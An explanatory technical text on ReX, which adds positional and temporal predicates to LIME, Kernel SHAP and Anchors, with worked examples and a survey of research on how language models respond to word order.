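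Swapping can also move two words farther apart. Swapping "fails" with "in" gives "He never in fails any exam", where "fails" is two places after "never" instead of one. This sample keeps both words in their original order but makes the test for "directly before" false, so it separates the features that deletion could not. An adjacent swap adds at most one place to a distance, but swapping words that are farther apart can add more. Swapping "fails" with "exam" gives "He never exam in any fails", with a distance of four. Neither sentence is good English, so the model's output may partly reflect the garbled wording. Since swaps add no words, the length of the original limits how far apart two elements can be.

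### ReX's two sampling procedures

The sequence of steps described earlier (replace, delete, swap) is the one that Liu and Zhang use in the AAAI paper. Let $t_{per}(x)$ be the set of inputs that the existing perturbation model can produce from $x$, $\mathrm{rf}(z')$ the set of all subsequences of $z'$, and $\mathrm{sf}(z,i,j)$ the sequence $z$ with the elements at $i$ and $j$ swapped. They draw samples from

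$$D^R=\Bigl\{\mathrm{sf}(z,i,j)\ \Big|\ z\in\!\!\bigcup_{z'\in t_{per}(x)}\!\!\mathrm{rf}(z'),\ 1\le i<j\le |z|\Bigr\}.$$

The formula puts no limit on the distance between $i$ and $j$. The preprint has the steps in a different order. There, Liu and Zhang delete elements, swap two that are at most $\pi$ places apart, and replace values last:

$$\mathrm{per}^t(x)=\bigcup_{\hat{x}\in \mathrm{prep}(x)}\mathrm{per}(\hat{x}),\qquad \mathrm{prep}(x)=\{\mathrm{sf}(x',m,n)\mid x'=\mathrm{rf}^*(x),\ 0<n-m\le\pi\}.$$

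Here $\mathrm{rf}^*$ removes random elements any number of times, and $\mathrm{per}$ is the existing perturbation model. Their experiments use $\pi=1$, so they swap only neighbours.

Replacing words last allows BERT to predict words that fit the altered sentence, but requires running BERT on each altered sentence. Replacing words first allows every sample to reuse BERT's predictions for the original sentence, although a word that fit the full sentence may no longer fit after the deletions.

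Read literally, both formulas always swap a pair, because they require two different positions. Ignoring replacements, this would leave 240 of the 304 sequences, or 129 of the 193 with adjacent swaps. It would exclude every sequence with fewer than two words and also the original sentence, unless a replacement happened to restore it. That can't be the intention, because LIME gives the original more weight than any other sample and Kernel SHAP requires an exact fit there. The prose also makes the swap optional. The AAAI paper describes "removing or switching features", and according to the preprint the program "can" switch two.

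For long inputs, most samples contain a swap even when swapping is optional, if the program samples uniformly from the possible sequences. With 20 words, 98% of the sequences contain a swap if any pair can be swapped, and 90% do if only adjacent words can be. To keep samples close to the original, the program should first use a fixed probability to determine whether to swap.

Liu and Zhang considered inserting new elements and shuffling the whole sequence, but left both out because sampling would take much longer and a simple explanation would fit the larger set of inputs less well. The first reason makes sense for insertion if a language model has to propose the new words, but it is weak for shuffling, which takes almost no time compared with a call to a large target model. The second reason is better. Under full reordering, 1,440 of the 1,957 sequences have five or six words, and nearly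 all of those are scrambles that nobody would write. A surrogate that has to fit them may describe the model's behavior on scrambles better than its behavior on sentences.

### Early evidence on word order

Swapping words is worthwhile only if the model responds to their order, and around 2020 several groups found that language models often didn't. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT and two related models on tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They selected examples that the models classified correctly, balanced them so that guessing would score 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five of the six tasks with two labels, between 75% and 90% of the predictions stayed correct. On the sixth, which was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to about 51%.

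One of the five tasks was SST-2, which uses sentences from the same collection of film reviews as Liu and Zhang's sentiment experiments. Shuffling all the words left 84% of the correct predictions unchanged. The models seem to have relied on single words such as "thrilling". Pham and colleagues took reviews that a model labelled correctly in all five of their shuffled versions, and looked up the word with the highest LIME score in a list of positive and negative words. If the word was positive, the review was always positive, and if it was negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. Swapping two nouns left 98% of the predictions unchanged. This is usually the right result, since such a swap seldom changes a film review's verdict, but Pham and colleagues count it against the models.

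They also compared LIME scores before and after shuffling. On four tasks the average importance of a word changed by only 0.008, compared with 0.036 on the grammar task. This result is weaker than it looks, because they again used only examples whose label had stayed the same after five shuffles.

A stronger version of the claim comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled each example 100 times so that no word kept its place. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave the right label to at least one shuffle of 98.7% of the examples, which isn't very surprising with three labels and 100 attempts. It is more informative that RoBERTa labelled about 71% of shuffles correctly when it had labelled the original example correctly,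 and 38% when it had labelled the original wrongly. A model that ignored word order would score 100% and 0%, so RoBERTa did respond to order, but in ways that often had little to do with meaning. When two experts labelled 200 shuffled examples that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, one got 58% right and the other 38%.

Models can also learn to use word order late in training. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pre-trained RoBERTa on text with the words of every sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on normal text. On average it scored only 3.3 points lower than a model with normal pre-training. Even on PAWS, a test built from pairs of sentences with nearly the same words in different orders, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the normally pre-trained model and 57.2% for a version with no information about position. This suggests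 the model could use word order when a task required it, though most of the tasks did not.

A model's accuracy on normal text is a poor measure of how much it uses word order. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two swapped words and then trained it on film reviews. The first step barely changed its accuracy on normal reviews, from 94.5% to an average of 94.2%, but lowered its accuracy on shuffled reviews from 84.3% to 77.0%. So two sentiment models with almost equal test scores can need quite different explanations.

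### Measurements on newer models

Large language models show the same dependence on the task. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three open models write out their reasoning on hard problems, shuffled all the words of that reasoning, returned it to the same model and prompted for an immediate answer. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after the shuffle:

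| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (CodeElo) | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 → 77.7 | 55.9 → 0.3 | 58.1 → 48.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 → 62.2 | 50.3 → 31.1 | 71.2 → 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 → 89.7 | 63.5 → 27.2 | 78.8 → 69.7 |

For two of the models, word order made almost no difference in mathematics. The reasoning usually contains the final number, often several times, so the model only has to find it. Hiding every occurrence of the correct answer, without any shuffling, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 18 points. Shuffling would break a C++ program, though, because its words have to be in the right order.

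The size of the shuffled unit matters too. When Chen and colleagues shuffled tokens instead of words, accuracy in mathematics fell to between 1% and 16%, because this breaks up words and numbers. Shuffling whole lines did much less harm. They report a loss of less than half a point across all models and tasks, but their programming results contradict this, with OLMo losing 9.6 points and GPT-OSS 6.9.

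Sentences can often be reordered without changing the correct answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on puzzles about who stands in front of whom, where the order of the premises doesn't affect the answer. Reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but rewording them as well lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11.2 points. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that shuffling the input in a paraphrase recognition task lowered GPT-4o's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 2.78% and left GPT-4o mini's almost unchanged.

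Moving words a short distance has a small effect on a model's accuracy. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, moved words up to five places and had a Llama 3.2 model answer questions from the Qasper data set. It scored 42.5% on the original text, 42.3% with 5% of the words moved, 41.4% with 10% and 37.4% with half. They trace this tolerance to the model's attention scores, which determine how much weight the model gives each earlier word when processing a word. The scores are approximately the sum of a distance term and a content term, with a correlation of 0.959. Moving a word a few places changes only the distance term.

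For sentiment, the closest test to ReX's adjacent swaps is in *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (Zheng, Zhao and Li, 2025). They swapped neighbouring words throughout customer reviews and measured agreement between the predictions before and after, with 1 meaning full agreement. On laptop reviews with openly stated opinions, average agreement was 0.79 for the largest Gemma-2 model and 0.58 for the smallest. Across models, agreement was lower for reviews that only implied an opinion (0.54) than for those that stated one (0.67), which is plausible because reviews of the first kind lack a word like "thrilling" that makes the sentiment clear.

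The smallest model's low score may have little to do with order. With a single worked example in the prompt, its agreement after the swaps was 0.0, but its agreement with the true labels was also only about 0.01 on unaltered text. A model that is close to guessing will change its answers after any edit. Comparing the swaps with trivial edits, such as adding a space, would help distinguish this instability from a response to order.

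Word order affects language models' internal representations. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly two language models represent the same sentences. The similarity was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase and 0.22 when it received the same words scrambled. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, but its effect grew towards the middle of the network. However, a change in the internal representation may not affect the output, and a perturbation explanation describes only the output.

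### When reordering changes nothing

If reordering an input hardly changes the output, the order features in a surrogate should get weights close to zero, and a list of words is an adequate explanation. This can be useful to know, because someone who reads "not bad" as a phrase will assume that the model does too, and would want to know if it gives "bad not" the same label. When order has so little effect, adding order features only makes the surrogate more likely to fit chance patterns in the samples.

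However, an effect that is small on average over a data set can still be large for a single input. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out. When *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* added irrelevant statements to its puzzles, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its accuracy hardly changed. An average can also hide rare changes, since most film reviews may keep their label after a shuffle while the few that contain "not bad" lose it. Those few are the reviews for which someone would want an explanation that includes word order.

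The result also depends on which reorderings the program tried. Swapping adjacent words may change too little to matter in a long text. A full shuffle can also fail, because a model may partly reconstruct the original sentence from its words. In Sinha and colleagues' inference experiments, BERT-like models were more likely to label a shuffled example correctly if its words had neighbours of the usual grammatical kinds. Such a model's output could stay the same when "The film was good, not bad" is scrambled but change when only "good" and "bad" are swapped, because the swap produces a normal sentence with the opposite meaning.

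Before fitting any order features, one can quickly check whether word order affects the output by shuffling all the words 50 times and comparing the results with the original output. If the label never changes, probably fewer than 6% of shuffles would change it, since the usual 95% upper bound is three divided by the number of trials. Random shuffles are likely to miss reorderings that leave a grammatical sentence, so it helps to add a few by hand, such as swapping "good" and "bad".

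## Predicates about position and order

Deletion and swapping change the length and order of the sequences given to a program, but a surrogate can learn from these differences only if some of its features reflect them. Since positional predicates can't distinguish a word that has moved from one that has been deleted, Liu and Zhang add two kinds of predicate, one for the position of a single element and one for the distance between two elements.

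### The definitions, worked by hand

As before, $x$ is the original input, $z$ is an altered one, and $\mathrm{ran}(x,k)$ is the set of values that match element $k$ of the original. A 1-D temporal predicate has the form

$$p^{1D}_{k,d,\mathrm{op}}(z) := \exists i \in \mathbb{Z}^+\,\bigl(z_i \in \mathrm{ran}(x,k)\ \wedge\ i\ \mathrm{op}\ d\bigr),$$

where $d$ is a positive whole number and op is one of =, <, >, ≤ and ≥. The predicate is true if $z$ has a match for element $k$ at some place $i$, and $i$ stands in the chosen relation to $d$.

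In Liu and Zhang's example, a model labels the sentence "He could solve only the problem" as negative. The anchor is a single 1-D predicate, which holds when "only" is in the second position or later. The table shows whether the predicate holds for this sentence and five others, ignoring capitalization.

| Sentence | Place of "only" | Second place or later |
|---|---|---|
| He could solve only the problem | 4 | true |
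| She only could solve the problem | 2 | true |
| Only he could solve the problem | 1 | false |
| He could solve the problem | none | false |
| Yesterday only he could solve the problem | 2 | true |
| Only he could solve the only problem | 1 and 6 | true |

The first three sentences come from Liu and Zhang, and the rule sorts them correctly, since the model classifies sentences like the third as neutral or positive. The fifth means almost the same as the third, but the rule groups it with the negative sentences. A 1-D predicate depends on a word's position, so it can't represent which words "only" modifies.

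A 2-D temporal predicate concerns two elements, $k$ and $l$:

$$p^{2D}_{k,l,d,\mathrm{op}}(z) := \exists i,j \in \mathbb{Z}^+\,\bigl(z_i \in \mathrm{ran}(x,k)\ \wedge\ z_j \in \mathrm{ran}(x,l)\ \wedge\ j-i\ \mathrm{op}\ d\bigr).$$

Here $d$ can be zero or negative, because $j-i$ is negative when element $l$ comes first. For "He never fails in any exam", which the LSTM labels positive, the anchor is "never" directly before "fails" ($j-i=1$). For the negative sentence about lectures, the anchor is "never" two or more places before "fails" ($j-i\ge 2$).

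| Sentence | $j-i$ | $=1$ | $\ge 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| He never fails in any exam | 1 | true | false |
| He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam | 6 | false | true |
| He never ever fails | 2 | false | true |
| He fails exams but never cheats | −3 | false | false |
| He fails in any exam | none | false | false |
| He never fails, but his brother fails | 1 and 5 | true | true |

"He never ever fails" meets the negative rule's condition even though it is praise. An anchor can have some exceptions, so one such sentence doesn't refute it, but a reader couldn't tell from the rule that this sentence is an exception.

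The choice between the two kinds of predicate affects which sentences an explanation covers. In the preprint, Liu and Zhang explain a positive label for "I hate that man but love her" with an anchor that requires "love" anywhere and "but" at the third position or later. "I love that man but hate her" meets both conditions, although it ends on a negative sentiment. A 2-D predicate requiring "but" before "love" would have excluded it.

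### "There exists a position"

Both definitions require only that a suitable position exists, so they still apply when the input's length changes. Deleting "Bob" from "Bob is not a bad boy" makes all six positional predicates false. But "not" is still two places before "bad", and "bad" is still at the second place or later, although it has moved from place five to place four. A predicate that specifies an exact place, such as "bad" at place five, still becomes false when an earlier word is deleted.

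The drawback is that any occurrence of the words can satisfy a predicate. "Only he could solve the only problem" satisfies the rule about "only" through the wrong "only". "He never fails, but his brother fails" satisfies the conditions of both anchors, which predict opposite labels. This sentence also satisfies the formula $j-i\ge 2$, even though Liu and Zhang's paraphrase of the formula, that "never" is not right before "fails", excludes it.

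Accidental matches can be much more common with measurements. If readings within a small interval count as equal, every reading in a flat stretch of a heart trace matches every other. Liu and Zhang largely avoid this in their experiments by accepting only the exact recorded value as a match.

A single element can match twice, because the definition does not require $i$ and $j$ to differ. In "very very good", elements 1 and 2 are the same word, so "very good" satisfies a predicate meant to concern two occurrences of "very", as long as the predicate allows a distance of zero.

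Some choices of $d$ make the predicate ignore position or order. A 1-D predicate with $i\ge 1$ is true whenever the element occurs, because every position is at least 1. This is the presence feature that the LIME package uses by default. Similarly, in a sequence of up to six words, $j-i\ge -5$ is true whenever both elements occur, so it expresses that the two matter together in either order.

A predicate covers a reversed pair only if its threshold is low enough. In the preprint, distances go down only to −1, which is enough for samples made with adjacent swaps, since a reversed pair always ends up side by side. But in "Bad manners are not his", "bad" comes three places before "not", so the predicate $j-i\ge -1$ is false for this pair.

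### Counting the vocabulary

For an input of $n$ elements, Liu and Zhang let $k$ and $d$ in the 1-D predicates run from 1 to $n$. In the 2-D predicates, $k$ is less than $l$ and $d$ runs from $-n$ to $n$. With five operators, the total number of predicates is

$$n + 5n^2 + 5\binom{n}{2}(2n+1).$$

The last term grows with the cube of the length. To limit it, Liu and Zhang use a window of 5 in their text experiments, which requires $|d-k|\le 5$ for 1-D predicates, and $|d|\le 5$ and $l-k\le 5$ for 2-D predicates.

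| Predicates | 6 words | 20 words | 20 words, window of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| 1-D | 180 | 2,000 | 950 |
| 2-D | 975 | 38,950 | 4,675 |
| Total | 1,161 | 40,970 | 5,645 |

In the sentence about lectures, "never" and "fails" are six places apart, so the window would exclude this pair, which Liu and Zhang use in their anchor. Their example presumably comes from a run with a wider window or none. In a 20-word sentence, the window also leaves words 7 to 14 without an exact presence predicate. For word 10, the closest substitute is "place 15 or earlier", which works for nearly all samples because deletion never moves a word later.

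Most of the 1,161 predicates for six words are redundant on sequences of up to six words in which no word repeats. Each original word has 30 1-D predicates, but only 15 differ in meaning. "Later than place one" and "second place or later" are the same condition, "before place one" is always false, and "after place six" is false for every sequence this short. Each pair of words has 65 2-D predicates, of which 27 are distinct and 9 are always false. In total, 495 predicates are distinct, 147 are always false and 519 are duplicates. Even more predicates coincide on ReX's samples. For example, no single swap can put "never" first and "fails" sixth while keeping all six words.

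The distinct predicates also overlap. If "only" is at the third place or later, it is also at the second place or later. In a sequence without repeats, each of the six words has six possible places and each of the 15 pairs has ten possible distances, so $6\cdot 6+15\cdot 10=186$ predicates are enough to build any weighted sum of all 1,161. One such set uses only the operator ≥, but it is less convenient to read because "exactly at place three" becomes the difference between "third or later" and "fourth or later". Liu and Zhang leave the removal of unimportant predicates to future work; its main purpose would be to reduce the computation needed to fit so many.

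Of the 1,161 predicates, 489 are true of the original sentence. Only these can appear in an anchor, because an anchor has to hold for the input it explains. When "Bob" is deleted, 320 of the 489 stay true.

### Reading one weight among many

Redundancy makes the individual weights in LIME and Kernel SHAP hard to interpret. On sequences of up to six words without repeats, the vocabulary contains "never" before "fails" four times, as $j-i\ge 1$, $j-i>0$, $j-i\ge 0$ and $j-i>-1$. If the order of the two words adds 0.8 to the output, ridge regression gives each copy about 0.2, and a user who sees only one of them will underestimate the effect by a factor of four. Ridge regression also favours conditions with more copies, because splitting a large weight among them lowers the penalty. For example, the condition that both words are present has six copies, while "never" directly before "fails" has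 only one.

Nested predicates cause a different problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surrogate gives "only" a weight of 0.1 for being present, −0.5 for being at the second place or later and 0.3 for being at the third place or later. The contributions add up as follows:

| Place of "only" | True predicates | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | 0.1 |
| 2 | present, second or later | −0.4 |
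| 3 or later | all three | −0.1 |

"Only" is the fourth word in "He could solve only the problem", so its total contribution is just −0.1, although the largest weight suggests that it lowers the output a lot.

The weights for the sentence about Bob add up in the same way. ReX's version of LIME gives "not" before "bad" a weight of 0.45, while "not" and "bad" get −0.16 and −0.11. The three weights add up to 0.18 in the original order, and the sum is −0.27 when the two words are reversed. This is a big improvement on plain LIME, which gave "bad" a positive weight. The effect of moving a word is the total weight of the predicates that become true minus the total weight of those that become false.

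### Why the predicates stop at two elements

Liu and Zhang use at most two elements because two are usually enough to cover a large range of inputs of different lengths, and because people have trouble understanding relations with more dimensions. The preprint adds that covering too many inputs would slow down sampling-based methods.

The vocabulary's size is an even stronger reason to limit predicates to two elements. A predicate for three elements would need two distances, each with its own operator. If these predicates were defined in the same way, a six-word sentence would have 84,500 of them and a twenty-word sentence about 48 million. Even with a window of 5 on each distance and each neighbouring pair, a twenty-word sentence would have more than a million. The claim that two elements usually suffice has less support, because Liu and Zhang's ablation removes the 1-D or 2-D predicates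 but never adds three-element ones.

An anchor can partly make up for the limit by combining predicates. Requiring "not" before "bad" and "bad" before "but" fixes the order of all three words, provided "bad" occurs only once. If it occurs twice, a different "bad" can satisfy each condition. A weighted sum can't require both conditions, because it adds a score for each pair, and a sentence that meets only one condition still gets part of the total.

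Some other patterns can't be expressed even with anchors. Although ReX can require two words to be adjacent, with a distance of one, it can't require that a particular word, such as "but", be absent between them. Nor can an anchor require that a word occur at least three times anywhere in the input, or that every request in a business record be followed by an approval.

### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for order, can express all of these patterns. The version for finite sequences, LTL$_f$, builds its operators from "next" ($\mathsf{X}$) and "until" ($\mathsf{U}$). *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines both at each position in a sequence, numbering positions from 0. The formula $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ is true at a position if there is a next position and $\varphi$ is true there.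 The formula $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ is true at a position if $\psi$ is true at that position or a later one, and $\varphi$ is true at every position from the current one up to, but not including, the one where $\psi$ is true. A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Two common abbreviations are $\mathsf{F}\varphi$, "$\varphi$ is true now or later", and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$, "$\varphi$ is true from now on".

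| Pattern | In ReX | In LTL$_f$ |
|---|---|---|
| "never" directly before "fails" | one 2-D predicate | $\mathsf{F}(\text{never}\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\text{fails})$ |
| "only" at the second place or later | one 1-D predicate | $\mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{only}$ |
| "not", later "bad", later "but" | two 2-D predicates, if "bad" occurs once | $\mathsf{F}(\text{not}\wedge\mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}(\text{bad}\wedge\mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,\text{but}))$ |
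| "never" before "fails", no "but" in between | not possible | $\mathsf{F}(\text{never}\wedge\mathsf{X}(\neg\text{but}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{fails}))$ |
| "very" at least three times | not possible | $\mathsf{F}(\text{very}\wedge\mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}(\text{very}\wedge\mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,\text{very}))$ |
| every request has a later approval | not possible | $\mathsf{G}(\text{request}\to\mathsf{F}\,\text{approval})$ |

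The longer formulas are hard for most people to read without practice. In process mining, which analyses records of business processes, researchers often use ready-made templates instead. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) uses Declare, a language whose two-activity templates pair an activation with a target. In the last row of the table, the request is the activation and the approval is the target. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) uses temporal logic directly, with a formula that forbids a manual check until an automatic one has been done. In both papers, the logic restricts which altered sequences the program may produce.

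Fionda and colleagues explain why a sequence satisfies or violates a given formula. In one of their examples, a delivery robot must eventually serve every request and must charge immediately after any low-battery reading. If the battery is low at the last step, that observation alone guarantees a violation, because no step is left for charging. They define an abductive explanation as a smallest set of observations that guarantees the result. It resembles an anchor with a precision of 100%, calculated over all possible sequences instead of estimated from samples. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of observations whose change could reverse the result.

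This certainty requires a known formula, which a neural network doesn't provide. Fionda and colleagues also fix the sequence length and tie each observation to a numbered step. The formula contains temporal operators, but the explanation lists observations at particular steps, much like a set of positional predicates, so deletion would cause the same problem.

For measurements, signal temporal logic replaces matching values with thresholds and adds time intervals to the operators. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, use it in a classifier called STELLE. One of its explanations, for data with four channels, is

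$$\mathsf{F}_{[30,40]}(x_1\ge 2.156),$$

which means that channel $x_1$ reaches at least 2.156 at some time between 30 and 40. The logic also measures how clearly a formula holds. Here the measure is the highest value of $x_1$ in that interval minus 2.156, so a peak of 2.5 gives 0.344 and a negative number means that the formula is false. ReX's predicates are only true or false.

STELLE can't explain an existing model because it is itself the classifier. It compares each series with a fixed set of formulas and bases its prediction on the results. Its explanations are readable, but it is considerably less accurate than several ordinary classifiers, with an average accuracy of 0.64 on ten data sets compared with 0.76 or more for the others.

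On the three data sets where Ferfoglia and colleagues examined the explanations, every local formula separated its series from all training series of other classes. Formulas for correct predictions averaged about 4 to 9 symbols. For misclassified series in the epilepsy data, formulas for the true class averaged 34 symbols. Perfect separation shows that a formula describes a difference between the classes, but the classifier may not have relied on that difference. Testing whether it did would require altering the series and comparing the formula with the classifier's new outputs.

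### Learning the patterns from the samples

Vazifehdoostirani, Buliga and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-oriented local explanation using context-aware process patterns*, do compare their explanations with a model's outputs on altered sequences. Their target models predict outcomes of business processes, such as whether a customer will accept a loan offer. Each input is a list of events with times and other data. The method extends an earlier framework called PABLO, and its steps are close to ReX's:

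1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidates, produces 200 altered event lists for each case. Half keep the original prediction and half reverse it.
2. The program searches these lists for useful patterns. It starts with single activities and extends them with relations such as "directly followed by", "eventually followed by" and "at the same time as".
3. For each pattern, it looks for an extra condition that separates the outcomes, such as the time between the two events or a change of employee.
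4. It counts how often each pattern occurs in each list and fits a decision tree to the target model's predictions. The path through the tree is the explanation.

For events that happen one at a time, "directly followed by" corresponds to $j-i=1$ in ReX, and "eventually followed by" to $j-i\ge 2$, because it requires at least one event in between. ReX creates every possible predicate in advance, whereas this method adds a feature only for patterns it finds in the samples. Using counts also lets the tree distinguish one phone call from three.

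One of their cases is an application for a $5,000 car loan with 25 recorded events, where the model predicted that the customer would not accept the offer. Vazifehdoostirani and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of held-out altered lists on which the tree and the target model agreed:

| Features in the decision tree | Patterns found | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Order patterns only | 21 | 82% |
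| Order patterns plus all event and case data | 21 | 92% |
| Order patterns with conditions on the data | 31 | 99% |

The 92% tree used one feature, whether the customer had selected the offer, and no order pattern. Order therefore seems to have mattered less in this case than the data attached to the events. The 99% tree included order but also required a credit score above 343.5. Across the five sets of records in the study, adding conditions to the patterns generally improved fidelity, by about 15% on some and very little on others. Explanations also took longer, averaging 250 to 300 seconds each on the slowest records, compared with 100 seconds for order patterns alone.

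Vazifehdoostirani and colleagues also tested the pattern search on hospital records where they had set the outcome themselves. In one version, the outcome was positive if a lactic acid test followed emergency triage within 15 minutes. The pattern search found this pattern and the decision tree ranked it first, while a search for order alone missed even the order of the two events. However, the pattern search also found the same pattern with a white blood cell count in place of the lactic acid test. The two tests occurred one after the other in 57% of cases, always with the same time stamp, so they can't be fully separated in these records. This kind of redundancy comes from the data, so a small vocabulary doesn't prevent it.

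The search also can't combine alternatives with "or". In the original hospital records, the outcome depended on whether a patient returned within 28 days of discharge, but the records had several codes for discharge. Since no single pattern could cover them all, the search selected a pattern in which the patient returned after a common blood test.

A more recent alternative, *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026), uses a causal model of the process, without temporal formulas, to estimate each event's responsibility for a prediction. Yaacov and colleagues report more stable and concise explanations than those of existing local methods.

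Patterns such as "eventually followed by" apply to event lists of any length, but Vazifehdoostirani and colleagues didn't test that advantage. They trained a separate target model for each length, from 7 to 35 events, so their fidelity scores don't measure how well an explanation predicts the output for a shorter or longer case.

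## Fitting LIME, Kernel SHAP and Anchors with temporal predicates

Once a program can sample sequences of different lengths and orders and test them with temporal predicates, it can fit a LIME, Kernel SHAP or Anchors explanation to the results. Liu and Zhang leave all three fitting procedures unchanged, which makes ReX easy to add to existing software. But the procedures must handle thousands of overlapping features, and Kernel SHAP loses its main theoretical guarantee.

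### The procedure

The program starts with a sequence $x$, a target model $f$ and a number of samples $N$.

1. List the predicates $p_1,\dots,p_m$ for $x$ (positional, 1-D and 2-D), using a window if $x$ is long.
2. Make an altered sequence $z$ by replacing some elements of $x$, deleting some, and possibly swapping two of those that remain.
3. Run the target model on $z$ itself and record the output $y=f(z)$.
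4. Test each predicate on $z$ and record the row $(p_1(z),\dots,p_m(z))$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $N$ rows.
6. Fit a weighted sum (LIME, Kernel SHAP) or a rule (Anchors) to the rows and outputs.
7. Show the user the predicates with the largest weights, or the rule.

The target model takes ordinary sequences as input, and only the surrogate receives the predicates, as rows of ones and zeros, as Liu and Zhang explain in the preprint.

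Plain Kernel SHAP first chooses a row of ones and zeros, then turns it into an input with a function that Lundberg and Lee call $h_x$. This doesn't work with temporal predicates, because many rows match no sequence. For example, no sequence can lack "b" and still have "a" before "b". The program therefore has to make the sequence first and compute the row from it.

Anchors draws its samples during step 6, because it needs sequences that satisfy the rule it is testing. With positional predicates, it can hold the rule's words in place and alter the rest. A temporal predicate doesn't fix a word's place, so a simple alternative is to draw sequences as in step 2 and discard those that don't satisfy the rule. If 10% of sequences satisfy it, this takes about ten draws for each one kept, but the program calls the target model only on those it keeps.

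### A complete example

Let the input be the sequence $(a,b)$, and let the model output 1 if $a$ comes before $b$ and 0 otherwise. Deletion and swapping yield five sequences: the empty one, $a$, $b$, $ab$ and $ba$. Suppose the program samples each once.

With only the presence of each element as features, the surrogate is $w_0+w_a p_a+w_b p_b$. Both elements have the same pattern of ones and outputs, so least squares gives them the same weight $w$, and the equations for the best fit reduce to

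$$5w_0+6w=1,\qquad 3w_0+5w=1.$$

The solution is $w=2/7$ and $w_0=-1/7$. Adding the feature "a before b" changes the fit completely:

| Sequence | "a" present | "b" present | "a" before "b" | Model's output | Prediction from presence | Prediction with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/7 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/7 | 1 |
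| ba | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/7 | 0 |

The presence features give $ab$ and $ba$ the same prediction, 3/7, although the model's outputs are 1 and 0. The squared errors add up to 4/7, while the squared differences between the outputs and their mean add up to 4/5. The surrogate therefore explains $R^2=1-\frac{4/7}{4/5}=2/7$ of the variation. Adding the order feature "a before b" makes the fit exact, with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 for the intercept and the other two weights.

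This example uses three hand-picked features. The full ReX vocabulary for a two-element input has 47 predicates, and nine of them are true of $ab$ and false of the other four sequences. Five of the nine are versions of "a before b", such as $j-i=1$ and $j-i\ge 1$, and the other four all mean "b is in second place". No regression on these five samples can distinguish whether the model responds to the order of the elements or to the position of "b". A longer input would help. For instance, deleting "a" from $(a,c,b)$ leaves $cb$, where "b" is in second place but "a" is missing.

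### LIME needs to choose among similar predicates

Ridge regression divides an effect among equivalent predicates, as it did with the copies of "never" before "fails". If it fits all 47 predicates with a very small penalty, it gives each of the nine equivalent predicates a weight of about 0.07 and gives no other predicate a larger weight. The surrogate still predicts all five outputs almost perfectly.

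Lasso has a different weakness here. It penalizes the sum of the weights' sizes, so the penalty is the same whether one of the nine predicates gets the whole weight or several share it. The choice between "a before b" and "b in second place" then depends on details of the software, such as the order of the columns. A simple remedy is to merge all predicates with identical columns before the fit and show the user every condition in the group. In the example, this leaves seven distinct columns, apart from predicates that are always false. Merging doesn't help with columns that are only similar, such as "third place or later" and "fourth place or later", so some selection or penalty is still needed.

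Longer inputs also have more predicates than LIME usually has samples. With a window of 5, a 20-word sentence has 5,645 predicates, while the LIME package takes 5,000 samples by default. An unpenalized regression could then fit the samples perfectly in infinitely many ways, including some that reflect chance patterns. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) suggests ten samples per unit of text for C-LIME, its variant of LIME for language models. That is 200 model calls for 20 words, but ten samples per predicate would require 56,450.

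Drawing more samples helps only if they are new. Deleting words and swapping at most one pair can turn a six-word sentence into at most 304 sequences, and up to 186 of the sentence's predicates can be independent of one another. A program that doesn't also replace words will eventually draw mostly repeats.

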